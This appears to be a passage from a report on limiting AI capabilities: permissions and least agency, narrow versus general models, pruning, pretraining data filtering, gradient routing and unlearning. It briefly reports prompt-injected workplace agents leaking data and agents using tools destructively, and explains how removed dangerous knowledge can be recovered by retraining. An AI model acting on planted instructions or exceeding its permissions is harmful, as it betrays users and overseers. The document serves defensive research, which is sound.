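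Whatever tools the model has, the system receiving its requests should decide which actions are allowed. Logging and limits on the number of actions can reduce damage, but OWASP does not count them as prevention. For the invoice reader, this guidance suggests a single tool that adds ledger entries through an account that cannot change or delete existing ones. A separate system would handle payments, and a person would approve them.

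OWASP (2026) ranked excessive agency third in the 2026 edition of its main list of risks for language-model applications. It had ranked sixth the year before, according to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a summary by the security company Invicti. OWASP compared its community's vote with records of real incidents for the first time. It collected 7,714 incident records, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. The vote made up three quarters of the ranking and the incidents one quarter, and both supported the rise of excessive agency.

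Incident counts are a rough guide to danger, because good defences keep attacks out of the records. Prompt injection, the use of planted instructions to manipulate a model, would have dropped out of OWASP's top ten on incident data alone, but OWASP kept it first. The new edition of the list begins its advice with "Stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled", and recommends designing the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when the model is fooled.

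This approach takes the model's abilities as given. It suits the many companies that rent a general model and can't change what it knows, because permissions are the main thing they can restrict. A company that can also choose a less capable model gets protection that doesn't depend on finding every unsafe tool or account setting.

### Many services or one general agent

Splitting a task into limited parts works for an invoice reader. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argued that it would also work, though less obviously, for AI that can do almost anything. Much earlier writing about AI risk imagined a single general agent that improves itself and pursues goals in the world. Drexler instead proposed a large collection of services, each doing a bounded task, that together could do everything the agent could.

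People want AI for tasks such as driving a car, designing a spacecraft or proving a theorem, none of which requires every ability. They will keep wanting new services, but developing a new service is also a task that other services can perform. AI research can likewise become increasingly automated without any one system rewriting itself. Drexler therefore concluded that a self-modifying general agent would add no compelling value and would be harder to build and control.

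Keeping development separate from use also makes testing easier. A translation system doesn't need to contain the machinery that built it, so its developers can test a stable product before releasing it. They can limit its size, information and memory from outside, even if they don't understand how it works internally. Drexler suggested several of these limits in the 2015 proposal for specialist systems. The services model adds competition between independently built systems, which can propose designs and look for faults in each other's work. This is harder when one agent does everything.

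A bounded service can still draw on a great deal of knowledge. Drexler's main example is a translator that might benefit from deep knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry, but is bounded because it receives a text, returns a translation and stops. Drexler expected training for quality and efficiency to concentrate all the translator's computation on that job, so that its components would "have no spare time to daydream about world domination". This addresses the danger that the translator pursues aims of its own. It does much less to prevent misuse, because the model still contains knowledge of chemistry that someone could extract.

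Drexler acknowledged that no clear line separates safe services from unsafe agents. Advanced services could help criminals, and interactions between services might produce harmful behaviour that no single service shows. Advanced services would also make general agents easier to build, and Drexler thought people would probably build such agents unless someone prevented it.

Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives reasons to expect that people will prefer agents. It responds to Holden Karnofsky's earlier proposal for "tool AI", which gives people information and leaves the actions to them. Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which calculates routes and displays the best one for a driver to accept or ignore. The essay also challenges Drexler's hope that limited systems can satisfy demand, though it isn't a reply to him.

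Part of the argument is economic, since people would rather be taken to their destination than given directions. Waiting for human approval also limits how much a faster system can help. If a person's checks take up half of a trading process's time, even infinitely fast software can only double its speed. People may also become worse at checking as the software improves. In "advanced chess", where players use chess programs during the game, people at first chose most of the moves. Eventually their interventions caused more losses than they prevented, and their role shrank largely to preparing openings.

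Gwern also argues that the ability to act makes a system more intelligent. A system that can choose its own training examples can concentrate on the ones it learns most from, and one that can run experiments can find information missing from existing data. The Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict human moves, but it became superhuman by playing against itself and exploring positions that human players had never recorded. An agent can also behave like a tool by choosing not to act, so given enough data to learn when acting helps, it should do at least as well as a tool.

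That last argument is about the best performance an agent could reach, and Gwern accepts that agents can be harder to build and need much more computation to train. Many of the useful actions happen during development or inside the model, such as choosing which part of an image to examine closely. A developer could use all of these actions to build a translator that only translates. Drexler's proposal allows for this, and even for agents with bounded tasks. The main disagreement is over whether people will be satisfied with such systems or will want agents with broader authority.

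Events since 2025 have supported Gwern on this point. In *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) wrote that chatbots had evolved in a single year into agents that plan, act and coordinate whole workflows. They listed cases of workplace assistants leaking data because of hidden instructions, and of agents using legitimate tools destructively. Organisations were adopting agents despite such risks, which is consistent with the economic argument. Their adoption is weaker evidence that agents are more intelligent, because a company might choose an agent just to save its employees' time.

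Drexler's picture of specialised systems has fared worse than the idea of combining services. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, observe that the most competent systems in any given domain are now general ones. Even a specialist model is usually a fine-tuned general model. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, an essay written more than four years after Drexler's report, criticised the report for neglecting foundation models, the large general models that developers adapt to many uses. The essay's author had come away from the report with the impression that developers would train a separate model from scratch for each task.

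In a later retrospective, *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler still described general intelligence as a property of flexible systems of services. *OWASP Top 10 Agentic Applications*, a guide from the security company Aikido, describes today's agents as combining tools, plug-ins and other agents while they run. But a combination that changes between runs lacks the stable structure that Drexler wanted developers to test in advance. OWASP's list for agents addresses this with a principle of "least agency", which means giving an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks.

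A company with a bounded task can still build a service limited to that task, whatever other companies prefer. Finding a narrow model for the service is harder.

### When a narrow skill needs broader training

The most direct way to get a narrow model is to train one from scratch on narrow data. Michaud and colleagues used an artificial task to study when this fails. A small neural network receives a string of zeros and ones and has to report whether the number of ones among certain digits is odd or even (their parity). In the main experiment, there were 64 digits and four simple skills, each of which was finding the parity of a different set of four digits. Four additional digits acted as switches that indicated which sets to count. The network had to find the parity of four digits when one switch was on, and of all 16 when all four were on, which is the composite skill.

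The network had to learn from examples which digits belonged to each set. Parity makes this difficult because changing any one of the 16 digits reverses the answer, so a network that has identified only 15 of them can do no better than guess.

The researchers trained 40 networks on equal amounts of all four simple skills and the composite skill. Each network had two hidden layers (the layers between input and output) of 128 neurons each. Within two billion examples, 27 of the 40 learned the composite skill, and those typically needed no more than 200 million. The researchers then trained 40 networks on the composite skill alone, and none learned it within two billion examples.

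The simple skills probably served as steps towards the composite one. A network can calculate the four small parities in its first hidden layer and combine them in the second. It then only has to learn the parity of four results, instead of finding all 16 digits at once. Further tests support this explanation. With a single hidden layer of 128 neurons, 19 of 40 networks learned the composite skill, and they learned it much more slowly. Widening that layer to 361 neurons gave the network about as many weights as the two-layer one, but only 16 of 40 succeeded, so the two-layer network's advantage probably didn't come only from its size.

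A developer who keeps only examples of the final task may therefore remove the easier material that makes the task learnable. But the experiment's "broad" data contained only the composite skill and its four components, so it doesn't show that a narrow skill requires training on everything. If a model meant to read invoices fails to learn from invoices alone, its developer could add simpler exercises in reading numbers or adding columns before turning to text from the whole internet.

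Michaud and colleagues call their task "fairly contrived" and say it is unclear whether real tasks show equally strong effects. Parity is unusually hard to learn because partial knowledge is useless, whereas a model learning to read invoices is already partly successful once it can find the dates. They also note that in many domains developers can train narrow models on narrow data. Self-driving cars, for instance, don't need to learn from the huge range of text used for language models.

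### Cutting a general model down

When narrow training doesn't work, a developer can make a smaller model from a general one. Pruning deletes neurons or other components that contribute little to the chosen task. Distillation trains a new, smaller model to imitate the large model's outputs on that task. Michaud and colleagues found that skills often share neurons, so pruning often can't remove abilities precisely.

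For this test, they trained networks on two separate families of parity skills, each with three simple skills and a composite of the three. They wanted to keep one composite skill and remove the other. They measured each neuron's importance by removing it and recording how much the error on the wanted skill changed. They then deleted the least important neurons and briefly retrained the network to repair the damage.

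In many networks, even the heaviest pruning that preserved the wanted skill left part of the unwanted one recoverable. Results varied with the network's random starting weights, and pruning sometimes separated the skills well. Some neurons were important for skills in both families. Ordinary training doesn't discourage this overlap, because it rewards correct answers regardless of which neurons produce them. Another explanation, from research on how neural networks work internally, is that they represent more features than they have neurons, so each feature has to be spread over several neurons.

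The researchers therefore trained the networks further on the wanted composite skill, adding a penalty called group lasso to the usual measure of error. The penalty treats all the weights belonging to one neuron as a group:

$$R=\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sqrt{w_{n,1}^2+w_{n,2}^2+\cdots}$$

Here *N* is the number of neurons, and the *w* terms under each square root are the weights belonging to neuron *n*. Training minimises the error on the wanted skill plus λ times *R*, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the network has two weights, 3 and 4. The penalty is √(9 + 16) = 5 if they belong to the same neuron and 3 + 4 = 7 if they belong to different neurons, so it favours concentrating a skill in fewer neurons. It also keeps pushing a neuron's weights towards zero when they are already small, unless they help with the wanted skill.

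After 10,000 training steps with λ set to 0.001, the researchers could prune the network more heavily without losing the wanted skill. They could not recover the unwanted skill at any level of pruning. In this small setting, the method worked for unlearning as well as for shrinking the network.

The researchers next compared pruning with distillation on images of handwritten digits, using only the even digits as the narrow task. The original network had two hidden layers of 1,200 neurons and recognised digits with 98.7% accuracy. They made smaller networks by training from scratch, by distillation, by pruning with group lasso, and by pruning first and retraining afterwards. Each network had to reach 97% accuracy. Both kinds of pruning gave better trade-offs between network size and the amount of training data needed than the other methods. With fewer than 25 hidden neurons, only aggressive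 pruning reached the target consistently. Group lasso was very sensitive to its settings.

For language models, the narrow task was predicting Python code. Michaud and colleagues pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a Meta model with about a billion parameters, and retrained it on Python. For a given size and amount of new data, pruned models performed much better than models trained from scratch or distilled from the larger Llama-3.1-8B. Group lasso made the model easier to prune but slightly reduced its performance, and pruning followed by ordinary retraining seemed more efficient overall.

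The researchers call this result tentative, partly because they did not adjust the training settings for each model size. The pruned model also has a head start, since it keeps some of what it learned in Meta's original training, while the others begin with random weights. The comparison is fair for a company that already has a general model, but it doesn't show that pruning would be cheaper if the company had to train that model first.

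The choice of what to prune hardly mattered after retraining. In one comparison, the researchers removed half the neurons and a fifth of the dimensions in the main channel that carries information between the model's layers. They removed the parts that seemed least important for Python in one version and random parts in the other. The carefully pruned model was better at first, but by the time retraining had brought it back to the original's error score of about 1.3, the randomly pruned one was at 1.301. At least with this method, the researchers found no separate set of Python neurons that they could keep while discarding the rest.

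If random cuts work about as well, successful pruning is weak evidence of which other abilities are gone. Michaud and colleagues did not test the smaller digit and language models outside their narrow tasks, so those experiments show how efficiently pruning preserves a wanted skill. Only the parity experiments tested whether an unwanted skill was lost. They also used a simple pruning method, and a better one might separate skills more cleanly. A company that prunes a general model into an invoice reader would still have to check whether the pruned model can write malicious software.

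How far a system can be narrowed may depend on why general models are so capable. Michaud and colleagues suggest that a general model might contain many separate mechanisms for particular tasks. If so, a developer could in principle transfer only the relevant ones to a small model. If the general model's abilities instead come from a single general algorithm, a narrow system may not be able to match them. Reading invoices probably doesn't require a general model's intelligence, but a narrow system meant to rival the best general models at mathematics might need it.

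## Filtering a dangerous subject out of the training data

Data filtering keeps a subject out of the training text from the start, whereas a developer who prunes a general model has to find out afterwards what the smaller model still knows. Filtering can produce a general model with one gap, such as a chat assistant that knows biology but not how to make a virus more dangerous. It is mainly an option for companies that pretrain their own models, so the company with the invoice reader would probably have to choose a model that another developer has already filtered.

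### The procedure

To build that chat assistant, a developer first has to define the forget domain and the retain domain precisely enough that two people would usually sort a document the same way. Some of these decisions are arbitrary. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to remove medicine from a model while keeping biology. They counted human physiology, virology and medical devices as medicine, but not psychiatry, public health or childcare. They based the boundary mostly on the topics in the medical exams they later gave the model.

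Next, people or a strong language model read a sample of the collection and mark what belongs in the forget domain. Labelling trillions of words this way would cost too much, so the developer uses the sample to train a classifier, a much smaller model that scores text by how likely it is to belong in the forget domain. The developer then runs the classifier on the whole collection and removes everything that scores above a chosen threshold.

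Finally, the developer trains the model on the remaining data and tests it on both domains. The best comparison is with an otherwise identical model trained on the unfiltered data. In an experiment at Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, 2025) drew their filtered text from a larger pool so that both models trained on the same number of examples. Otherwise, the filtered model might have done worse just because it had less training data.

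If the results are poor, the developer has to adjust the filter and train the model again. Casper and Mindermann describe such experiments as expensive, error-prone and slow. This is one reason most published evidence comes from models far smaller than commercial ones.

### What a filter misses and what it wastes

Recall and precision measure a filter's mistakes. Recall is the share of the dangerous text that the filter removes, and precision is the share of the removed text that is dangerous.

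Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Suppose a collection contains 10 trillion tokens, of which 10 billion are dangerous. A filter with 95% recall removes 9.5 billion of the dangerous tokens and leaves 0.5 billion. If its precision is 50%, half of what it removes is harmless, so it also removes 9.5 billion harmless tokens.

The harmless text that the filter removes is less than a tenth of one percent of the collection. But the filter is much more likely to misclassify vaccine research as dangerous virology than to misclassify a recipe, so most of this loss falls on neighbouring subjects that the developer wanted to keep. The 0.5 billion dangerous tokens that remain would fill several thousand books.

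Lowering the threshold removes more dangerous text but also more harmless text. If recall rises to 99% and precision falls to 10%, only 0.1 billion dangerous tokens remain, but the collection loses 89 billion harmless ones.

Precision is hard to maintain because dangerous text is rare. In the example, only one token in a thousand is dangerous. A classifier that wrongly flagged just 1% of harmless text would remove about 100 billion harmless tokens, and its precision would be below 9%. On a test sample with equal amounts of dangerous and harmless text, the same classifier would have a precision of 99%. A developer who tested only on such a sample would badly underestimate how much of the removed text was harmless.

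Real filters face this trade-off too. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites a classifier for hazardous biology from the *Deep Ignorance* experiments on open-weight models. The classifier had 98% recall and 44% precision, and using it meant removing more than 8% of the training data.

Researchers often combine the two numbers into an F1 score:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

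The score is 1 for a perfect filter and about 0.66 for the one with 95% recall and 50% precision. It gives equal weight to both kinds of mistake, which may not suit a developer who worries more about missing dangerous text than about removing harmless text.

### Removing weapons knowledge

Chen and colleagues tried to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. They compared six kinds of classifier. The simplest measured how often a document mentioned terms from a suspicious list, relative to its length. The ones that needed the most compute were large language models, including one that followed written instructions about what to flag.

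The researchers had no labelled documents for testing the classifiers, so they generated some. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote harmless documents by answering ordinary science questions, and a version without refusal training wrote harmful ones by answering questions about weapons. On these documents, the large model with written instructions got the best F1 score, 0.96. A much smaller model, fine-tuned on labelled examples, scored 0.94. The large model was too expensive to run on the whole collection, so the researchers used the small one for the main scan.

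Chen and colleagues also tried using the large model as a second step after the small one. This filter slightly increased the trained model's knowledge of weapons instead of reducing it. They suspected that real web documents differed too much from the generated ones on which the large model had done well. A classifier's test score is therefore weak evidence that it will work as a filter, and the developer has to train a model on the filtered data to find out. The researchers chose the small classifier alone.

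They measured the result with multiple-choice questions from WMDP, a test of knowledge that could help someone make weapons of mass destruction. Guessing gives a score of 25%. The unfiltered model scored 33.7% and the filtered one 30.8%. Chen and colleagues describe this as a 33% reduction, because they count only the part of each score above guessing:

$$\frac{30.8-25}{33.7-25}=\frac{5.8}{8.7}\approx 0.67$$

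The filtered model kept about 67% of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. It showed no significant drop on tests of chemistry and biology, prose, code or general knowledge. The mathematics results were noisier, and filtering helped at some thresholds and hurt at others.

In absolute terms, the score fell by 2.9 percentage points, or about three questions in every hundred. If each model picked at random whenever it couldn't answer a question, the unfiltered model could answer about 12 questions in a hundred and the filtered one about 8. The researchers give a margin of 0.4 points on each score. With the two scores at opposite ends of their margins, the reduction could be as small as 25% or as large as 41%.

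The experiment is good evidence that filtering can reduce a model's weapons knowledge without obviously damaging its other abilities. But the unfiltered model was only medium-sized and had little knowledge of the subject to remove. The experiment also doesn't show how much of the filtered model's remaining knowledge came from documents the filter missed and how much the model inferred from ordinary science.

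### Filtering single tokens

Deleting whole documents is an imprecise way to remove a subject from training data. In the educational web text that Rathi and Radford used, about 77% of documents contained at least one medical token. Their document classifier flagged 18% of documents as medical, but only half of the tokens in those documents were medical. Deleting those documents would also remove the non-medical half, and it would leave all the medical text in the other documents.

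A model can learn from scattered remarks. Rathi and Radford mention GPT-2, an early language model trained on English documents that occasionally quoted a French phrase. Its developers could still get some basic French out of it.

Rathi and Radford therefore filtered individual tokens in two ways. Suppose a document contains the sentence "The nurse inserted the catheter before lunch", and the classifier flags "inserted the catheter". With masking, the model still reads the whole sentence, but training doesn't teach it to predict the flagged words. Removal also replaces those words with a placeholder, so the model never sees them. Masking keeps the sentence coherent, but the model might learn something about catheters from reading the word in context.

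To train a classifier for this, Rathi and Radford needed labels for single tokens. They got them from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a language model's internal activity into many separate features. Another language model described what each feature responded to, for example "references to health and medical information". Rathi and Radford kept 600 medical features and labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens with weaker medical activity, so that it covered all of a phrase such as "insert the catheter" and not just the last word.

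This was too slow for the full collection, so they used the labels to train a faster classifier. It processes text in both directions, because the meaning of a word such as "virus" may depend on whether "infected the patient" or "infected the laptop" follows it. They pretrained it partly on medical articles, and its F1 score on web text was 0.89, compared with 0.81 for a larger general-purpose model.

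### The 7,000-fold slowdown

With this classifier, Rathi and Radford trained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They measured each model's loss on medical articles, which is its average error in predicting the text. They then asked how much compute an unfiltered model would have needed to reach the same loss. Compute is the total amount of calculation used in training. The slowdown is

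$$\text{slowdown}=\frac{C_f}{C_b(L_f)}$$

where *C<sub>f</sub>* is the compute that went into the filtered model, *L<sub>f</sub>* is the filtered model's loss, and *C<sub>b</sub>(L<sub>f</sub>)* is the compute an unfiltered model needs to reach that loss. For the largest model, token removal produced a slowdown of more than 7,000. In other words, its loss on medical text matched that of an unfiltered model trained with a seven-thousandth of the compute. Filtering whole documents produced a slowdown of only about 30.

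The figure is less dramatic when expressed as loss, which falls slowly as compute grows. If each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 10%, a 30-fold slowdown means that the filtered model's loss is about 17% higher than the unfiltered model's, and a 7,000-fold slowdown means that it is about 50% higher. The second increase is about three times the first, which is still a large difference but much smaller than the difference between 7,000 and 30.

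The estimated 7,000-fold slowdown probably also relies on extrapolation. The researchers gave larger models proportionally more text, so the largest model used roughly 900 times as much compute as the smallest. A 7,000-fold slowdown therefore seems to require extending the unfiltered models' curve to models smaller than any they trained.

Results from the other tests, which don't depend on this calculation, also favour token filtering. After instruction training, the largest filtered models scored close to chance on questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the US medical licensing exam. Filtering hardly changed their scores in other sciences and in non-science subjects, although token filtering slightly reduced their knowledge of biology.

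The filtered models' written answers to health questions were often nonsense. When asked how adults get botulism, the model trained with masking gave bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, the model trained with removal answered that a cold involves a lack of heat. Claude Sonnet 4 graded the answers and marked far fewer of them correct than the unfiltered model's. Rathi and Radford report a tenfold drop in correctness in one place and a drop of up to twentyfold in another, so the exact size is uncertain.

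These answers are reassuring if the aim is to withhold medical knowledge, but they also show that a filtered model can fail to detect the gap in its knowledge and give a confident wrong answer to somebody who is ill.

### Label errors and larger models

The best token classifier disagreed with its reference labels on 11% of tokens. To see how much such errors matter, Rathi and Radford randomly flipped some of the classifier's decisions before filtering. Small increases in the error rate made filtering much less effective, and further increases had progressively smaller effects.

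They found that a strict threshold can partly compensate for a poor classifier. It removes nearly all the medical text and much harmless text, but a large enough model can still learn the other subjects from what is left. This worked in models of up to 521 million parameters, though the strictest filters reduced performance on everything. Losing harmless text would be a serious drawback for a developer already short of good text.

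Other results make token filtering look more practical. Labels for whole sentences or documents were nearly as good as token labels for training the token classifier, so a developer may not need a sparse autoencoder. A strong token classifier could also improve on the labels it got from a weaker one, while a strong document classifier could not. But filtering has to begin early, because the effect was about ten times weaker when the researchers waited until 40% of training was over.

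It is less clear how filtering will work for the largest models. Rathi and Radford found that the slowdown grew with model size. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, found the same trend in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. They suspect that small models learn mostly general features of language, which they can pick up from any text, while larger ones learn more facts specific to a subject and so lose more when that subject is left out.

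The trend might reverse, because larger models also learn more from each example. A sufficiently capable model might master a dangerous subject from the few passages the filter misses, or from material it finds with a search tool. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists the effect of model size as an open question, along with whether dangerous abilities can emerge from text that a filter has correctly approved.

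Rathi and Radford chose medicine because their models were too small to show dangerous abilities. Medicine is probably easier to filter than attacks on computer systems, because it has a distinctive vocabulary, while attackers and defenders use many of the same words and skills. Their classifier also detects medical knowledge, but a developer wants to remove whatever text contributes most to the ability, and that text may not mention the subject. Their labels came from models far more capable than the ones they trained, and the developer of the world's most capable model would have no stronger model to do the labelling.

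### Whether a model must know bad material to refuse it

A model that has never seen harmful material might not recognise a harmful request, just as an invoice reader that knows nothing about fraud might accept forged invoices. The best evidence for this objection concerns toxic text, such as insults and hate speech. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney et al., 2023) found that removing toxic text made a model less likely to produce such text, but also worse at identifying it.

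Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tried adding toxic text instead. They trained models of about a billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text and varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive posts. They then tried several ways to make each model less toxic. The most successful was steering, which shifts some of the model's internal activity away from toxicity while it writes. The table gives toxicity scores, from 0 to 100, for the models' continuations of prompts from one test set.

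| Treatment after pretraining | Clean text only | With 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on preferred answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The model trained on 4chan text was more toxic than the clean model when untreated, but less toxic after any of the treatments. Strong steering made it worse at predicting ordinary text, while weak steering did little damage. The benefit was greatest when about 10% of the training text was toxic, and Li and colleagues advise developers to find the best proportion for their own models by experiment.

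Their explanation is that a concept that rarely appears in training shares its internal representation with unrelated concepts, so steering against it disturbs those too. With more examples, the model represents the concept more separately. They confirmed in a tiny artificial model that adding data for a rare pattern made its representation more distinct.

If the same were true of dangerous subjects, filtering would make refusals harder to teach. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their largest chat models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. On new health questions, the model trained with token removal refused about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary questions. The model trained with masking refused slightly less often than the unfiltered one. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as health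 questions.

They reconcile this with the toxicity results by explaining that a model can recognise a medical question from words that hardly ever appeared in its training. Toxic text is mostly made of familiar words, so the model has to understand how someone is using them. In a further test that supports this explanation, filtered models could separate medical from other text almost as well as unfiltered ones, but small models trained with token filtering were much worse at telling neurology from infectious disease.

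A developer can therefore probably teach a filtered model to refuse an entire subject, but not to answer some questions within it and refuse others. This makes filtering a poor way to stop a model from being abusive or to help it detect fraud, because both require fine distinctions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise finds that filtering seems to work better for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours.

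### Gradient routing

Even a good filter misses some dangerous text, which the model then learns from. With gradient routing, the developer keeps the dangerous text in the training data but confines what the model learns from it to one part of the network, and deletes that part afterwards.

Ordinary training adjusts each weight using a gradient, which shows how changing that weight would affect the model's error. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) multiplies the gradients by a mask that depends on the text. For text about viruses, for example, the mask can be one inside a chosen region of the model and zero everywhere else, so that only that region learns from the text.

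Routing can also capture text that nobody labelled. In one experiment, the researchers routed the word "California" to a single number in the model's internal activity. After training, that number was also associated with Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, which the researchers hadn't routed. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. Once a region of the network has learned features useful for virology, it also helps the model predict unlabelled virology text. The model then makes fewer errors on that text, so training teaches the rest of the network less about the subject.

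Gradient routing worked best when labels were incomplete. The researchers trained a small model on children's stories and tried to remove its knowledge of stories that mention trees or forests. When they labelled only some of those stories, gradient routing removed more of this knowledge than filtering did, though it made the model worse at other stories. Filtering was the most robust method when they labelled all the stories that mentioned trees or forests.

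The researchers also tried to remove virology from a model with 700 million parameters by routing only 20 words or word fragments, such as "virus" and "vaccine". Deleting the region at first damaged the model's predictions of ordinary web text more than those of hazardous biology, but brief retraining repaired most of the general damage. Even after the model was retrained on two biology examples, its loss on biology was 0.18 above the original level, compared with 0.03 for web text. The results depended heavily on which words and region the researchers chose.

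Shilov and colleagues improved the method by dividing the text into three groups. Text clearly in the forget domain updates only the region that will be deleted. For some of the clearly harmless text, they switch that region off, so the rest of the network learns to work without it. All other text trains the whole network as usual, so a developer can leave doubtful documents unlabelled. Siddiqui and colleagues note that methods which control how a model learns, unlike filtering, can often tolerate poor recall if their precision is high.

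To measure how much knowledge escapes, Shilov and colleagues trained small models on stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove the Spanish. In one run, they left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the region, the model performed about as well in Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, or about 0.7% of the unlabelled text. That share fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. With filtering, all of the unlabelled text would have had its usual effect on the model.

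They next trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology. They compared their method with a weak filter that removed only biology articles and a strict one that also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. At any given level of performance on other subjects, their model performed worse on biology than either filtered model. It also kept some knowledge of chemistry and medicine that the strict filter removed. The penalty was equivalent to about 5 or 6% of the training compute.

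Roland and colleagues gave each dangerous subject its own small module. They trained a model with 800 million parameters on general text and four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. By switching modules on or off, they could get a model with none of the four subjects or any combination of them. Filtering would require a separate training run for each combination.

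When every document had a label, the modules removed subjects about as well as filtering did. When the researchers left half the documents unlabelled, the model with modules still predicted text on the removed subjects as well as an unfiltered model does after 60% of its training, compared with 85% for the filtered model. The modules did better, but 60% is still a lot, even if much of it reflects general skill with language. These percentages measure progress within a single training run, so they can't be compared with the 7,000-fold slowdown.

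Filtering is simpler for a developer with reliable labels and one subject to remove. Gradient routing is more attractive when labels are poor, or when the developer wants to keep a complete copy of the model for trusted users who need the subject. That copy contains everything the developer wanted to withhold, so somebody has to guard it. Roland and colleagues warn that gradient routing would add complexity that leading developers might prefer to avoid, and they don't know whether later training would weaken the separation. Neither method can cleanly remove an ability that overlaps heavily with a useful one.

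Filtering can also be combined with suppression. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) alternated normal training on filtered text with steps that made the model worse at predicting medical text. This made medicine harder to teach back to the model than filtering alone did.

### What developers report

In August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of two models. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company filtered harmful content out of the pretraining data, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", by reusing the CBRN filters from its earlier model GPT-4o. According to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), the company also roughly halved the text it used from several biology datasets. Halving a dataset is a much weaker measure than removing it, because the model is still trained on the subject.

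The card's section on pretraining doesn't give the filters' precision or recall, the amount of text they removed, or a comparison with an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data. Without these, nobody outside the company can judge how much the filtering reduced the models' knowledge of biology. Training a second model of this size would be very expensive, but a developer could easily publish the other figures.

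Rathi and Radford write that most leading AI companies use at least basic filtering for safety, citing reports from OpenAI, Google and Meta. Companies filter out different material, and it doesn't always relate to dangerous abilities. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes filters for personal data and for sexual or otherwise unsuitable content. The model's developers plan to add filters for specific harms in future training.

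Filtering is also the usual safeguard for models that work with biological sequences instead of ordinary language. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) gives two examples. The developers of Evo 2, which learned from genomes, left out viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells, and the developers of ESM3-open left out a large set of viral proteins. A viral genome is easier to identify than a dangerous paragraph because scientific databases already record which organism a sequence came from. Researchers don't yet know whether filtering becomes more effective as these models grow, as it does in language models.

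## Testing whether a removed ability stays removed

The simplest way to test a chat assistant whose developer has filtered out virology is to ask it virology questions. Even if it does no better than guessing, the ability may still be in the model. The questions may be in a format it handles badly, or a little further training may restore the ability.

Scores can also make a model look more knowledgeable than it is. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues found in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions in WMDP, the multiple-choice test that Chen and colleagues used to measure their filter. They dropped the questions that three other language models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also made a harder version with 1,076 questions, in which testers measure the probability the model assigns to each answer separately,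 without showing it the options together.

A removed ability can return in three ways. Someone can train the model further on the missing subject, or put the missing information into the prompt, perhaps with a search tool. The model can also infer what is missing from the material the developer left in. A test of removal should cover all three.

### Why unlearning is quickly undone

Unlearning is the usual method when a model has already learned the subject. A leading technique is RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark*. Each layer of a language model turns the text it receives into a long list of numbers, the model's internal activity, and passes it to the next layer. RMU fine-tunes the model so that text from the forget domain produces activity close to a fixed random pattern, while other text produces the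 same activity as before. Training minimises

$$\lVert h(x_f)-r\rVert^2+\alpha\,\lVert h(x_r)-h_0(x_r)\rVert^2$$

where *x<sub>f</sub>* is text from the forget domain, *x<sub>r</sub>* is text from the retain domain, *h* is the activity of the model in training, *h*<sub>0</sub> is the activity of the original model, and *r* is the random pattern. The number α sets how strongly training protects the retain domain. Afterwards, a question about virology sends something close to noise to the later layers, and the model answers badly.

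Unlearning takes much less compute than filtering the data and training again, but it can leave the knowledge in place. Deeb and Roger (2024) set a strict standard for removal in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* For example, if a model has lost the fact that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948, its weights should be the same as if the year had been 1949. In information theory terms, the weights and the answer must have zero mutual information.

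Deeb and Roger devised a practical test of whether unlearning removes facts from a model's weights or only hides them. They took 785 facts that a model was supposed to have unlearned, retrained it on 628 of them, and asked it about the other 157. They chose independent facts, so that learning the year of one event would not help with the year of another. If the retrained model answered correctly, the answers must still have been in its weights.

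Deeb and Roger tried this on Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, using RMU and two other unlearning methods. The facts included dates of twentieth-century events, general exam questions and a cleaned-up set of WMDP questions. After retraining, the unlearned models were at least 88% as accurate as the original model given the same retraining.

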